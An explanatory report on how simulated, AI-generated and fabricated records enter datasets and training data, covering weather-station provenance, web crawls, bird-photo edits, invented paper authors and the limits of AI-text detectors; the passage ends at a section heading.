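# Synthetic Content in Training Data and the Detection of Fabricated Sensor Readings

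## How does an observation become training data?

Synthetic content in training data is text, imagery, sound or measurements that a computer program generated and that a machine-learning model later learns from. Developers add much of it on purpose, but it causes problems when nobody knows it is there. A model of the weather, shipping or language should learn about the world from records of the world, and a number that a simulator computed looks exactly like one that a thermometer reported. Detecting fabricated sensor readings is a closely related problem, which involves determining whether any event produced a given record.

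In this report, an *observation* is a record that something in the world produced, such as a thermometer reading or a photograph. A *recording* is an observation stored as a signal, such as an image, a sound, a track or a series of readings. A *simulation* is data that a program computes from a model of how the world or a sensor behaves, rather than a record of an actual event. *Synthetic content* covers both simulations and the output of generative models, which are trained to produce new text, images or sounds like the ones they learned from. *Contamination* is the presence of synthetic content in a dataset whose users take it for observations, so the same file can be harmless in one dataset and contamination in another. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate placement of material in training data to change what a model learns.

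Telling these apart depends mostly on *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it. Much of that record disappears between the sensor and the model for ordinary reasons of storage and convenience.

### From a thermometer to a weather model

An airport thermometer converts an electrical signal into a temperature reading, and the station sends out the reading with an identifier and a time. It doesn't send the signal itself or most of what one might want to know about the circumstances, such as whether the sensor was due for recalibration or whether a lorry was idling next to it.

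In the United States the report goes to MADIS, a system in which NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, pools and checks readings from many station networks. According to NOAA's *MADIS Meteorological Surface Quality Control Checks*, a program first tests whether the value lies within fixed limits, which for air temperature are −60 and 130 °F. It then tests whether the value changed by more than 35 °F in an hour and whether it is consistent with the station's other readings. For example, a dewpoint (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) fails if it is above the air temperature. The last test, the "buddy check", compares the reading with an estimate based on neighbouring stations. If the difference is large, the program repeats the estimate, leaving out one neighbour at a time, to find out whether the station or a neighbour is wrong. A reading that passes every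 test is marked V, for "verified". Each reading also carries codes showing which checks ran and which it failed, so a user can still see much of its history at this stage.

Archives for climate research condense observations further. GHCN-Daily, NOAA's archive of daily weather, holds one row per station and day and does not keep the individual readings within the day. According to AWS, the Amazon cloud service that hosts a copy, each row has three flags, for the measurement, its quality and its source. The source flag identifies the collection that supplied the value, and NOAA receives those collections from national weather services and from its own archives. When NOAA merges them, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, it screens incoming data for stations of unknown or questionable identity, matches the others to stations already in the archive, and tests the values for duplicates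 and outliers. This is close to a test of origin, but a limited one, I would guess because NOAA cannot visit every station.

In NOAA's hourly archive, for example, the station names and coordinates come from inventories that the data providers supply, according to NOAA's *ghcnh DOCUMENTATION*.

Forecasting models use hourly readings. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a global weather model partly on station readings. The team used MADIS data from about 5,000 airport stations and, by 2024, some 15,000 stations in denser regional networks, and added ship and buoy reports from a marine archive. Where a regional station reported several times an hour, they kept the reading closest to the hour. They dropped readings that MADIS flagged as bad. The marine archive has no such flags, so they discarded its temperatures outside −20 to 40 °C. They then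 removed temperatures from all three sources that were more than 5 °C away from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that fits a physical model of the atmosphere to a wide range of observations.

During training, the model receives a temperature with a position, an elevation, a time offset and a marker for land or sea. The station's identifier, network and quality flags are used before training and are not passed to the model.

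### From a camera to an image collection

A camera usually stores the time, its make and sometimes its position in the image file. Many websites re-encode images on upload and drop those fields. The web page adds an address, the surrounding text and often *alt text*, a short description for when the browser cannot show the image.

Then a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, finds the page. The nonprofit Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008 and gives its archive away free. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

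The file format determines how much provenance information a developer gets. WARC files can hold both the request and the server's response, WAT files hold metadata and links, and WET files hold only the body text, without the page's code or images (Common Crawl, *Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, 2024). *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed WARC files and 5.84 of WET. A developer who starts from WET therefore works with about 7% as much compressed data, and loses any label a publisher put in the page's code to mark text as machine-generated. The time of the crawl is worth keeping, because a page captured in 2012 cannot have come from a chatbot released in 2023. It can't show whether a machine wrote a newer page, and the share of newer pages that machines wrote is hard to establish.

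For pictures, the best-documented public example is *LAION-5B* (2022). Its makers extracted image addresses and alt-texts from the WAT files, downloaded the pictures, and removed texts under five characters, files under 5 kilobytes and redundant images. The main filter then used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers that are close together when a description fits a picture. The makers dropped English pairs with a similarity score below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports 50 billion pairs before this step, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports 5.85 billion in the finished collection. The textbook still gives quality filters, language identification and removal of duplicates as the typical sequence.

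Removing duplicates works imperfectly. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. When it works, it can also lose information about where an image came from. For example, it may merge a credited photograph on a news agency's site and a copy on a wallpaper site into one entry with one address.

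For each picture, *LAION-400M* (2021), the predecessor of LAION-5B, provides a sample number, the web address, a Creative Commons licence where there is one, a tag for sexual or otherwise unsafe content, the similarity score, and the height and width. It does not include the photographer, date or camera, and no field records whether the picture was taken with a camera at all. A model trained on this kind of data receives only the pixels and caption of each picture.

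### Four cases that look alike in a dataset

Google trained its weather model partly on synthetic data that was deliberately added and labelled. The model's temperatures had been strongly biased in the Andes, the Himalayas and parts of the high-latitude oceans, where stations are scarce. Rasp and colleagues added 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations and filled them with values interpolated from ERA5 or from a physics-based forecasting system. This greatly reduced the biases without reducing accuracy at real stations held out of training. ERA5 incorporates real measurements, but no thermometer stood at the pseudo-stations' locations. The pseudo-stations don't count as contamination because the developers knew which values were synthetic.

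Synthetic data can also lose its label. If someone copied the combined table without the column that separates stations from pseudo-stations, the next user would have thousands of invented stations and no way of noticing. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, positions from simulated sailing races have turned up in ship-tracking data.

A real recording altered by software is harder to classify. *Shorthand codes*, a third party's documentation of NOAA's quality codes, includes the letter R for a value that the agency's software computed to replace the original. Such a value describes real weather at a real station, but the thermometer did not record it. The R lets users decide whether to keep the value. Phone cameras make comparable changes when they sharpen and denoise every picture, usually without attaching a code that a dataset builder would see.

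Deliberate fabrication covers readings that no sensor took and readings that a sensor took of conditions staged to mislead. Staged readings are hard to detect from provenance alone, because a thermometer with a heat gun pointed at it still works correctly and reports its true identifier and the true time. People also fabricate readings without intending to poison a model's training data. For example, a haulier might invent a temperature log for a refrigerated lorry to get past an inspector.

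### What a plausibility filter tests

Suppose two records give the same temperature for the same place and minute, but one was measured with a thermometer and the other was made up and typed in. A check that uses only the temperature, place and time must return the same result for both. This holds for range limits and for comparison with neighbours, however strict the thresholds. Such checks can establish that a measurement could have happened, but whether it did depends on how the record was made, and the record's content may carry no trace of that.

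A pseudo-station's values are interpolated from ERA5, so they match ERA5 exactly and would pass Google's 5 °C test by a wider margin than most real readings. The test can also reject true readings. Cold air pools in valleys at night, so an accurate reading there can differ from a coarse reconstruction. NOAA mentions the same difficulty for its own neighbour comparison. Rasp and colleagues applied the 5 °C test only to training data and evaluated the finished model against readings filtered by the quality flags alone, which suggests that they did not consider every outlier an error.

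CLIP filtering has the same gap, because it scores only how well a text describes an image. A generated lighthouse captioned "lighthouse at dusk" should score well, while a genuine holiday photograph whose alt-text is a file name will probably be removed. Matching against a list instead tests whether an item is already known. Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the collection, leaves out 2,236 links that were identified by comparison with fingerprints of more than 16 million known illegal images and addresses. This method catches only items that someone has already found and listed, so it would miss a newly generated picture.

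Plausibility filters still catch broken instruments and careless forgeries, and they make forgery harder because fabricated readings must agree with those from neighbouring stations.

### How to measure a detector

A detector for fakes usually gives each item a score and flags items that score above a threshold chosen by the user. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of fakes that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold flags more fakes but also more genuine items, so either rate means little without the other.

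Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Someone cleaning a dataset cares more about *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are fake. It depends on how common fakes are. If *p* is the share of fakes among all items, then

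precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

If a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% checks 100,000 temperature records, of which 1,000 are fake, it flags 900 of the fakes and 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine records. Its precision is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%, and a curator who deletes everything flagged loses more than five genuine readings for each fake removed. If 50,000 of the 100,000 records were fake, the same detector's precision would be about 95%.

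The AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on *p*. It can also hide differences between detectors. One detector might score 90% of fakes above every genuine item and the other 10% below every genuine item, while another scores all fakes above 90% of genuine items but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. The first can catch 900 of the 1,000 fakes with no false alarms, but the second cannot catch any without first flagging 9,900 genuine records. Test sets often contain equal numbers of fakes and genuine items, and precision measured on such a set will be far too high for a collection in which fakes are rare. For most training sets, *p* is unknown.

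## How have simulated and generated records been taken for real ones?

### Sailing races with no boats

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Satellites and antennas on shore also pick up the broadcasts, and websites and companies combine them into a worldwide record of shipping. Conservation groups use that record to monitor activity at sea, including fishing.

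In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the data analyst Bjorn Bergman describes how invented boats got into vessel-tracking data. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch and a partner organisation, SkyTruth, had for years seen ships in impossible places, such as crossing Antarctica or circling in the Utah desert. In those cases a real vessel was broadcasting from the water, and only its coordinates were wrong. Then they found groups of sailing boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic that did not seem to be broadcasting at all.

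The boats came from simulated races that a website ran in 2019 and 2020. The organisers computed realistic AIS positions for every participant and sent them to a public ship-tracking site. Such sites depend on contributors, who normally forward positions received by an antenna but can send computed ones through the same connection. The invented boats so appeared on the map beside real traffic. Ships at sea were not affected, because they exchange positions directly by radio. But the tracking sites pass their data on to other providers and to subscription services for marine monitoring, whose customers had no reason to know about the racing website.

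The analysts noticed a contradiction between the boats' positions and the way those positions had apparently been received. The data attributed them to antennas on shore, which typically reach about 60 miles at most. When the analysts looked up the boats' identities, they found the racing website. The same check would have found nothing wrong with a simulated race close to the coast. The tracks themselves gave little away, and Bergman calls tracks of this new type extremely plausible. (His team later found false tracks of warships too, and suspects that a similar simulator produced them.)

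### The NORAD alarm of 1979

Simulated data was mistaken for real data long before generative AI. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which accompanies a set of declassified documents, reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and that the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure. The usual story is that somebody loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion. Newspapers printed that story at the time on the basis of Pentagon briefings, and Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became Secretary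 of Defense, repeated it in his memoirs.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memoranda, contains the official explanation to President Carter. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote that a "test attack scenario" had entered the live display by accident and that the operators could not immediately tell that it was spurious. The system was designed to forward warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so the simulated attack reached them before anyone had assessed it. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received a telephone call reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when a third caller told him that the other warning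 systems showed no launches.

The command centres could find this out because they also received information directly from the sensors and could compare it with NORAD's display. Within a minute of the first alert, officials had begun to see inconsistencies. The satellites that detect missile launches were working normally and showed none. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The officials formally judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

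Brown considered the system vindicated. He also wrote that the military had made a recurrence impossible by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning. This seems too confident, since nobody could reproduce the failure, but the rule does address the most obvious way for test data to get into the display.

In June 1980 NORAD's computers raised more false alarms, without any simulation. The computers routinely sent messages reporting "000" missiles, and, according to the Pentagon, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The sensors again showed nothing unusual. This time, according to the National Security Archive, Brown warned Carter to be prepared for further false alerts.

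### An oriole that became a blackbird

Volunteers now supply much of the information about where animals and plants live. On iNaturalist, anyone can upload a photograph or sound recording of an organism with a date and place, and other users help identify the species. eBird collects lists of birds its users have seen, and the Macaulay Library at Cornell University stores the users' photographs and recordings. Scientists use these records to find out, for example, whether a species is moving as the climate warms.

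An iNaturalist user uploaded a photograph from Brazil that seemed to show a red-winged blackbird, a common North American bird. It would have been Brazil's first record of the species. *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), from the Chinese popular-science outlet 果壳 (Guokr), reports that iNaturalist's staff found that the bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common in Brazil, and that a Google AI tool had altered the photograph. Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* describes the edit as innocent and says that iNaturalist's database no longer shows the image.

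Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues from iNaturalist and elsewhere discussed the problem in a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026. To show how easily it happens, they gave Google's Gemini 3 a genuine photograph of an epaulet oriole from the Macaulay Library with the instruction "make this look better". The new picture almost perfectly resembled a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus. They expected it to fool expert ornithologists and image classifiers, but their figure, which eBird reprints in its rules for contributors, reports no test of either.

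Press reports don't always distinguish the commentary's experimental pair of pictures from the false record actually uploaded to iNaturalist. In the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, for instance, the Brazilian photographer asks for a picture that would "look better", the same words used in the experiment. The photographer may have used the same instruction, or the report may have merged the two cases.

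Asking an AI tool to improve a photograph of an animal can change the species it appears to show, because the tool generates a new image from the photograph and the instruction and has to invent whatever the photograph does not show. Guokr asked two tools to make a distant photograph of a black kite clearer. The photograph was taken from behind, with the head out of view. Both tools added a head, and the result combined a head seen from the front with wings seen from the back. In another test, two tools brightened the eyes of a sooty-headed bulbul, a species with dark brown eyes. One made them yellow and the other red. Naming the species in the instruction improved the eyes, but the tool then extended the red patch under the tail down to the legs.

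The invented details probably come from birds that the model has seen often. There are many photographs of red-winged blackbirds and few of epaulet orioles, and Guokr reports that the commentary also gives this as a possible explanation. If this is correct, the errors will tend to turn rarely photographed species into commonly photographed ones rather than occur at random, and a tool that ignores location can place the commonly photographed species on the wrong continent.

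Small changes can be just as misleading. In an example from eBird, an AI "enhancement" of a grasshopper sparrow photograph removed the food from the bird's bill, generated a false lower bill, and added a dark stripe beside the throat that grasshopper sparrows do not have. eBird warns that its curators could find such a picture very hard to detect.

Some people also upload pictures of animals that never existed. In November 2025 a picture of a willow tit, an extremely rare bird in northeast Scotland, appeared on a Scottish birding site. Ryan reports that Lees recognised it as a fake from the deformed feet and beak. On iNaturalist, the mantis specialist Kris Anderson found a generated picture of a dead leaf mantis, supposedly from Malaysia. Its head, antennae and markings matched nothing he knew. An unfamiliar pattern is weak evidence by itself, since a new species would also have one. *Synthetic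 Species* (2026) calls on the international commission that governs animal names to ban AI-generated imagery in taxonomy.

### What 1,400 flags can show

iNaturalist's users have flagged about 1,400 of its more than 610 million images for AI use, according to the Irish Examiner. That is a little over two images in a million. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* reports that about 600 of them carry a mark for fully generated content.

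These figures include only what people noticed and reported. Nobody has measured what share of AI-altered images users catch, so the total can't be calculated from the number of flags. 1,400 flags would mean that the platform held 1,750 such images if users flagged 80% of them, or 140,000 if they flagged 1%. Some flags may also be wrong, and iNaturalist lets contributors contest them.

The platform's rules make the count harder to interpret. In *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image*, iNaturalist asks users to flag media that is wholly or mostly AI-generated. For a real photograph edited until it is no longer accurate, it asks them to vote in a separate quality assessment instead. Lees believes retouched pictures are much more common than invented ones, so the flags may leave out most cases of the more common problem.

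In the iNaturalist forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a contributor suggested a way to measure how often generated observations go unnoticed. Staff could upload a limited number of them through a few supervised test accounts, then record how many are flagged by users and how many reach "Research Grade", the status iNaturalist gives to observations whose identification the community has confirmed. This would produce a detection rate, at least for the generators and species tested. It would also mean deliberately putting false records into a scientific database, so staff would have to make sure they could remove every one.

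Even 140,000 altered images would be only about one in 4,400 on the platform. A few false images may matter little for a common species with many thousands of photographs. But the low overall share is a poor guide to the reliability of the rarest records, because the first record of a species in a country can depend entirely on a single picture.

### The platforms' rules

Both platforms allow cropping and moderate adjustments to colour and exposure, but reject generative fill, which replaces part of a picture with invented content. They differ on some edits between these extremes. The table compares iNaturalist's editing rules with those shared by eBird and the Macaulay Library.

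| Treatment | iNaturalist | eBird and Macaulay Library |
|---|---|---|
| AI noise reduction in photographs | Acceptable | Acceptable only at very low levels that invent no detail |
| AI upscaling | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Noise reduction in sound recordings | Acceptable, including filters that isolate a sound | Not acceptable, though light filtering is |
| Real media edited too far | Users vote on its accuracy; a negative result makes the observation "casual grade" | Curators add an "Over-edited" tag; the media stays public |
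| Wholly or mostly generated media | Users flag it; a notice replaces it and the observation becomes "casual grade" | Curators add an "Artificial" tag; only the contributor and Cornell staff can still see it |

Downgrading an observation to casual grade keeps it out of research databases, according to The Next Web. The Macaulay Library also gives its "Artificial" tag to real photographs edited so heavily that they no longer depict the animal reliably, which would cover the retouched oriole.

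eBird warns that AI noise reduction is likely to introduce false detail even at default settings, while iNaturalist generally accepts the automatic enhancements of phone cameras because photographers have little control over them. Banning every software-altered picture would exclude much of what volunteers upload, so both platforms have to judge whether an edit changed something that matters for identification. This usually requires the original photograph or an expert who knows the species.

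Enforcement depends mainly on contributors following the rules and on other people noticing when they don't. eBird asks contributors to keep the camera data in their files because it may need the data to verify photographs in future. For now, it recommends uploading a blurry original rather than an improved copy. Contributors lose only a better-looking picture, and following this advice would have prevented the false blackbird.

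### Authors who never lived

Scientific papers are records too, since they are supposed to report work that somebody did. In a 2026 preprint, *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung looked for papers whose authors appear to have been invented by language models.

A language model asked to invent an expert tends to choose the same few names. Researchers who started from this observation prompted various models, with 30 prompts per condition, and found that the names also come in groups. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) gives examples. One pair is Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and Elena Vasquez was particularly common in text from Claude Sonnet 4. Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova came from Gemini, and Elara Voss came from ChatGPT.

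The researchers then searched academic databases for these names. They found 1,655 records with such names as authors on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. An automated process had registered the records within 60 days. They listed journals that do not exist and publication dates earlier than their upload dates.

Every record nevertheless had a genuine DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases use for a publication. Anyone with a free Zenodo account can get one. A DOI shows that somebody registered a document, but readers may easily assume that a journal has checked the contents. Other services can collect records automatically through their DOIs. Brzozowski and Chung found the invented names on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, and in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two research search engines that had indexed them without verification.

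The names alone are weak evidence that the authors are invented, because real people can be called Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that some of the names may belong to real researchers. The nonexistent journals, false dates and burst of uploads are much stronger evidence in combination. A search for known names misses fabricated papers under other names and could include a few genuine ones, so the figure of 1,655 is not an estimate of how many fabricated papers Zenodo holds.

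Brzozowski told Maiberg that it may also soon be harder to identify the model behind a text from the names of its invented authors, because those names are spreading across the web and new models learn from it. A name once typical of one model could then appear in the output of many.

### The microscope that does not exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on errors and fraud in science, investigated the phrase in February and found it, or the variant "vegetative electron microscope", in nearly two dozen articles. One was a 2024 paper whose senior author was an editor at the publisher Elsevier. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it was "content" with the wording.

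The phrase probably comes from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, printed in two columns. According to Gizmodo, one investigator told Retraction Watch that software converting a scan of the page to text had read straight across the gap between the columns and joined words from unrelated lines. No simulator or generative model produced the phrase, so it did not begin as synthetic content in the sense used here.

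A second error produced the same phrase elsewhere. According to РБК-Украина (RBC-Ukraine), the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single mark, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. The English abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 contained the wrong word. GPT-3 cannot have written these papers, because OpenAI did not release it until 2020.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, asked whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they gave various models passages from the 1950s literature that contained the scanning error and checked whether the models continued with the false phrase. GPT-3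 did, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. RBC-Ukraine reports that the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

This is good evidence that GPT-3's training data contained the phrase. A model trained without it would be unlikely to join those words, and GPT-3's response to text from the old papers suggests that the data included the faulty scans or copies of them. GPT-2's failure to complete the phrase does not prove that its training data lacked it. GPT-3 trained on different data, but it was also a much larger model, and larger models memorise more of their training data.

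The route into the model is also an inference. The researchers consider Common Crawl the most likely source, but they could not check GPT-3's training data because, as they write in The Conversation, OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists contamination from Common Crawl as a possible cause.

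Tracing how the phrase got into any particular paper is even harder. An author could have made the Persian translation error again, copied the phrase from an earlier article, or accepted a sentence from a language model. RBC-Ukraine reports that automatic checking tools now treat the phrase as a marker of AI-generated text, but that conclusion would be wrong for the 2017 and 2019 papers. Publishers have corrected or retracted some of the affected papers, according to ZME Science. Removing the phrase from training data is harder, because a filter that deletes every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

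### From a database into a trained model

In three of these cases, somebody knew from the start that the record was not a plain observation. The race organiser had computed the positions, NORAD's staff were running a test, and the photographer had asked for an edit. That information was lost when the data moved to a system that had no place for it or where nobody entered it. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the Zenodo records, because a person or program gave them false dates and journals, but nothing suggests that the aim was data poisoning. The microscopy phrase never had a label, because nobody had noticed that the text was wrong.

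People caught the errors using information from outside the record, such as the reach of an antenna, satellite readings, the known range of a species or the date of an upload. False records that pass all such checks don't become documented cases, so the known examples make fabricated data look easier to catch than it is.

Showing that a false record entered a database is relatively easy, because anyone with access can find it there. Such evidence exists for the invented boats, the altered oriole and the Zenodo papers. It is harder to show that a trained model learned from a record. A developer can look for the record in the training data, or retrain the model without it and compare the results. An outsider can usually only try to make the model reproduce something so distinctive that it is unlikely to have come from anywhere else.

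Of the cases here, only the microscopy phrase has passed a test of that kind. The test would not work for the Zenodo papers, because their invented names came from language models. If a new model suggests Elena Vasquez as a volcano expert, it may have learned the name from Zenodo, from other web pages, or from the same older texts that led earlier models to produce it. An invented sailing track is even harder to trace, because a model that learns how vessels move would combine it with many real tracks and might never reproduce it.

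Altered bird photographs can enter a model's training data directly, because Merlin, an app that identifies birds from pictures and sounds, is trained on the Macaulay Library's archive. eBird says that the accuracy of uploads directly affects the accuracy of the app. No published test shows that altered photographs have made Merlin worse. Cornell could investigate this more easily than most outsiders could with a commercial language model, because it holds both the archive and the tags. It could check how many of the images now tagged "Artificial" were in Merlin's training data, and whether the app makes fewer mistakes when trained without them.

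## How much of the crawled web is machine-written, and can it be filtered out?

Researchers' estimates of how much text on the web was synthetic in 2025 and 2026 range from about a tenth to about half. The figures differ because the studies counted different things. All of the studies rely on software that uses a text's wording to estimate whether a language model wrote it.

### How text detectors work

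A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A chatbot writes by choosing mostly from the more likely tokens. Statistical detectors run a finished text through a language model and check how predictable its tokens were. A common measure is *surprise*, the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. Low average surprise is evidence that a machine wrote the text.

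Predictable wording is weak evidence by itself that a machine wrote a text, because a recipe is more predictable than a poem whoever wrote it. Binoculars, an open detector that several studies use, therefore divides the text's average surprise (how unpredictable its words are to a language model) by a baseline, which is how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related model reading the same text. The lower the ratio, the more the text looks machine-written. Binoculars still makes mistakes on text that language models have memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used it to classify whole websites and labelled htmlbible.com machine-written because the site hosts the Bible, which training data often include.

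Stock phrases also cause a problem, because people and chatbots use them equally, which dilutes the average score. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared human news text with continuations by a Llama 3 model. Where the tokens were least predictable, the model's choices were 9.69 times as probable as the human ones, but elsewhere they were only 1.38 times as probable. The paper's detector therefore scores only the least predictable part of a text.

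The other main approach is to train a classifier on examples. Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, is a small Llama model further trained on human texts paired with versions that chatbots had generated or edited. It gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and the user chooses the cut-off. Such classifiers do best on material like their training examples. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Open Pangram caught about 90% of fully machine-generated English texts when the test included the collection it had trained on, and about 72% without that collection.

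When He and Govindan made 67 new websites with Wix, a commercial site builder that had overhauled its AI system in September 2026, their statistical detector, a classifier based on Binoculars, recognised none of them as machine-written. It also missed every site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. It failed even though statistical detectors don't learn from the output of particular chatbots, which Guo and colleagues say is typically an advantage with new ones. Pangram's commercial classifier correctly labelled all 660 of the new Wix posts that He and Govindan tried and all 660 pages from 2014, probably because the company keeps training it on the output of newer models.

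Many texts have both a human and a machine author. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) tested detectors on machine-written texts partly replaced by human passages. (They call this human material "contamination", almost the reverse of the sense used here.) They combined three text collections with three language models and set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. The detector Binoculars caught 92.0% of the untouched machine texts but only 58.8% when human passages replaced a fifth of the text at random places.

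The logarithm explains much of this drop. One token with a probability of one in a thousand adds as much surprise as ten with a probability of one half, so a few unusual human words can outweigh a long machine-written passage. Li and colleagues therefore capped how much any one token could contribute, which raised the detection rate to 85.7%. The cap seems to fix one specific weakness, since it improved Binoculars by less than one percentage point on RAID, a public benchmark that disguises machine text in eleven ways, including paraphrasing. Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of language, that no detector can work if humans edit the text enough.

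### Pages, websites and articles

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl through Open Pangram. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages collected in July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%. According to Pew, only about 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, and these are not a random selection.

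Dolezal and colleagues (2026) examined English websites in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages. They found that by mid-2025 about 35% of new websites were wholly or partly written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, looked only at articles and listicles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that the share of new ones written mainly by AI reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near half since early 2025.

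The table adds two studies with other denominators.

| Study | Sample | Detector | The share is of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, July 2026 | Open Pangram | All pages | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The dated pages in that sample | Open Pangram | Pages published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | About 10,000 English pages a month from the Internet Archive | Pangram v3 | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
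| Graphite | 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | New articles since early 2025 | About 50% |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites with at least 15 usable English pages | Binoculars | Sites first captured in 2026 | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls | Open Pangram, and Binoculars for English | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | About 24%, after correction |

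Pew's figures of 10% for all pages and 35% for newer pages come from the same crawl. The overall figure is lower because a crawl made in July 2026 also collects pages that people wrote in 2009. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages and wrongly flags 1% of older ones, newer pages must make up about 26% of the crawl for it to flag 10% overall. Nobody can check that share directly, because most pages have no date. The true share may well be larger if undated new pages, such as product listings, contain less machine text than dated ones.

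Graphite's figure is higher partly because it counts only articles and listicles, the kind of text chatbots produce most easily, while Pew's dated pages can be of any kind. Pew's 35% also covers the whole period since November 2022, including the early months, when Graphite too found much lower shares.

Counting websites gives yet another result. According to Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal and colleagues took one address per site, so a plumber's homepage counted as much as a content farm. A study by He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared one advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts between them. A count of sites would include them as only 18 entries, although their pages could outnumber those of thousands of small sites. The 20.9% in the table applies only to sites whose earliest sampled page dates from 2026. For all sites captured since 2020, the figure was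 7.3%.

The definitions of machine-written text differ too. Graphite counted an article only if most of its text seemed to be AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues included pages that AI had substantially edited, as well as those it had generated. The detection system by He and Govindan was meant to exclude human writing that AI had polished, and it wrongly flagged less than 1% of the test sites on which a chatbot had only rewritten human text.

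The studies support each other less than their number suggests, because all except *DeGenTWeb* used a Pangram detector. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open and commercial detectors tend to miss the same texts, so agreement between them shows little about what both overlook. Bestvater and colleagues made a rough check without a detector by counting how often features that chatbots favour appear in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. People may have picked up these habits from chatbots, so the counts are better evidence that machine-written text is increasing than of how much it has increased.

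All these figures are for text. Dolezal and colleagues excluded images and video, and there is no reason to expect the same share among images.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

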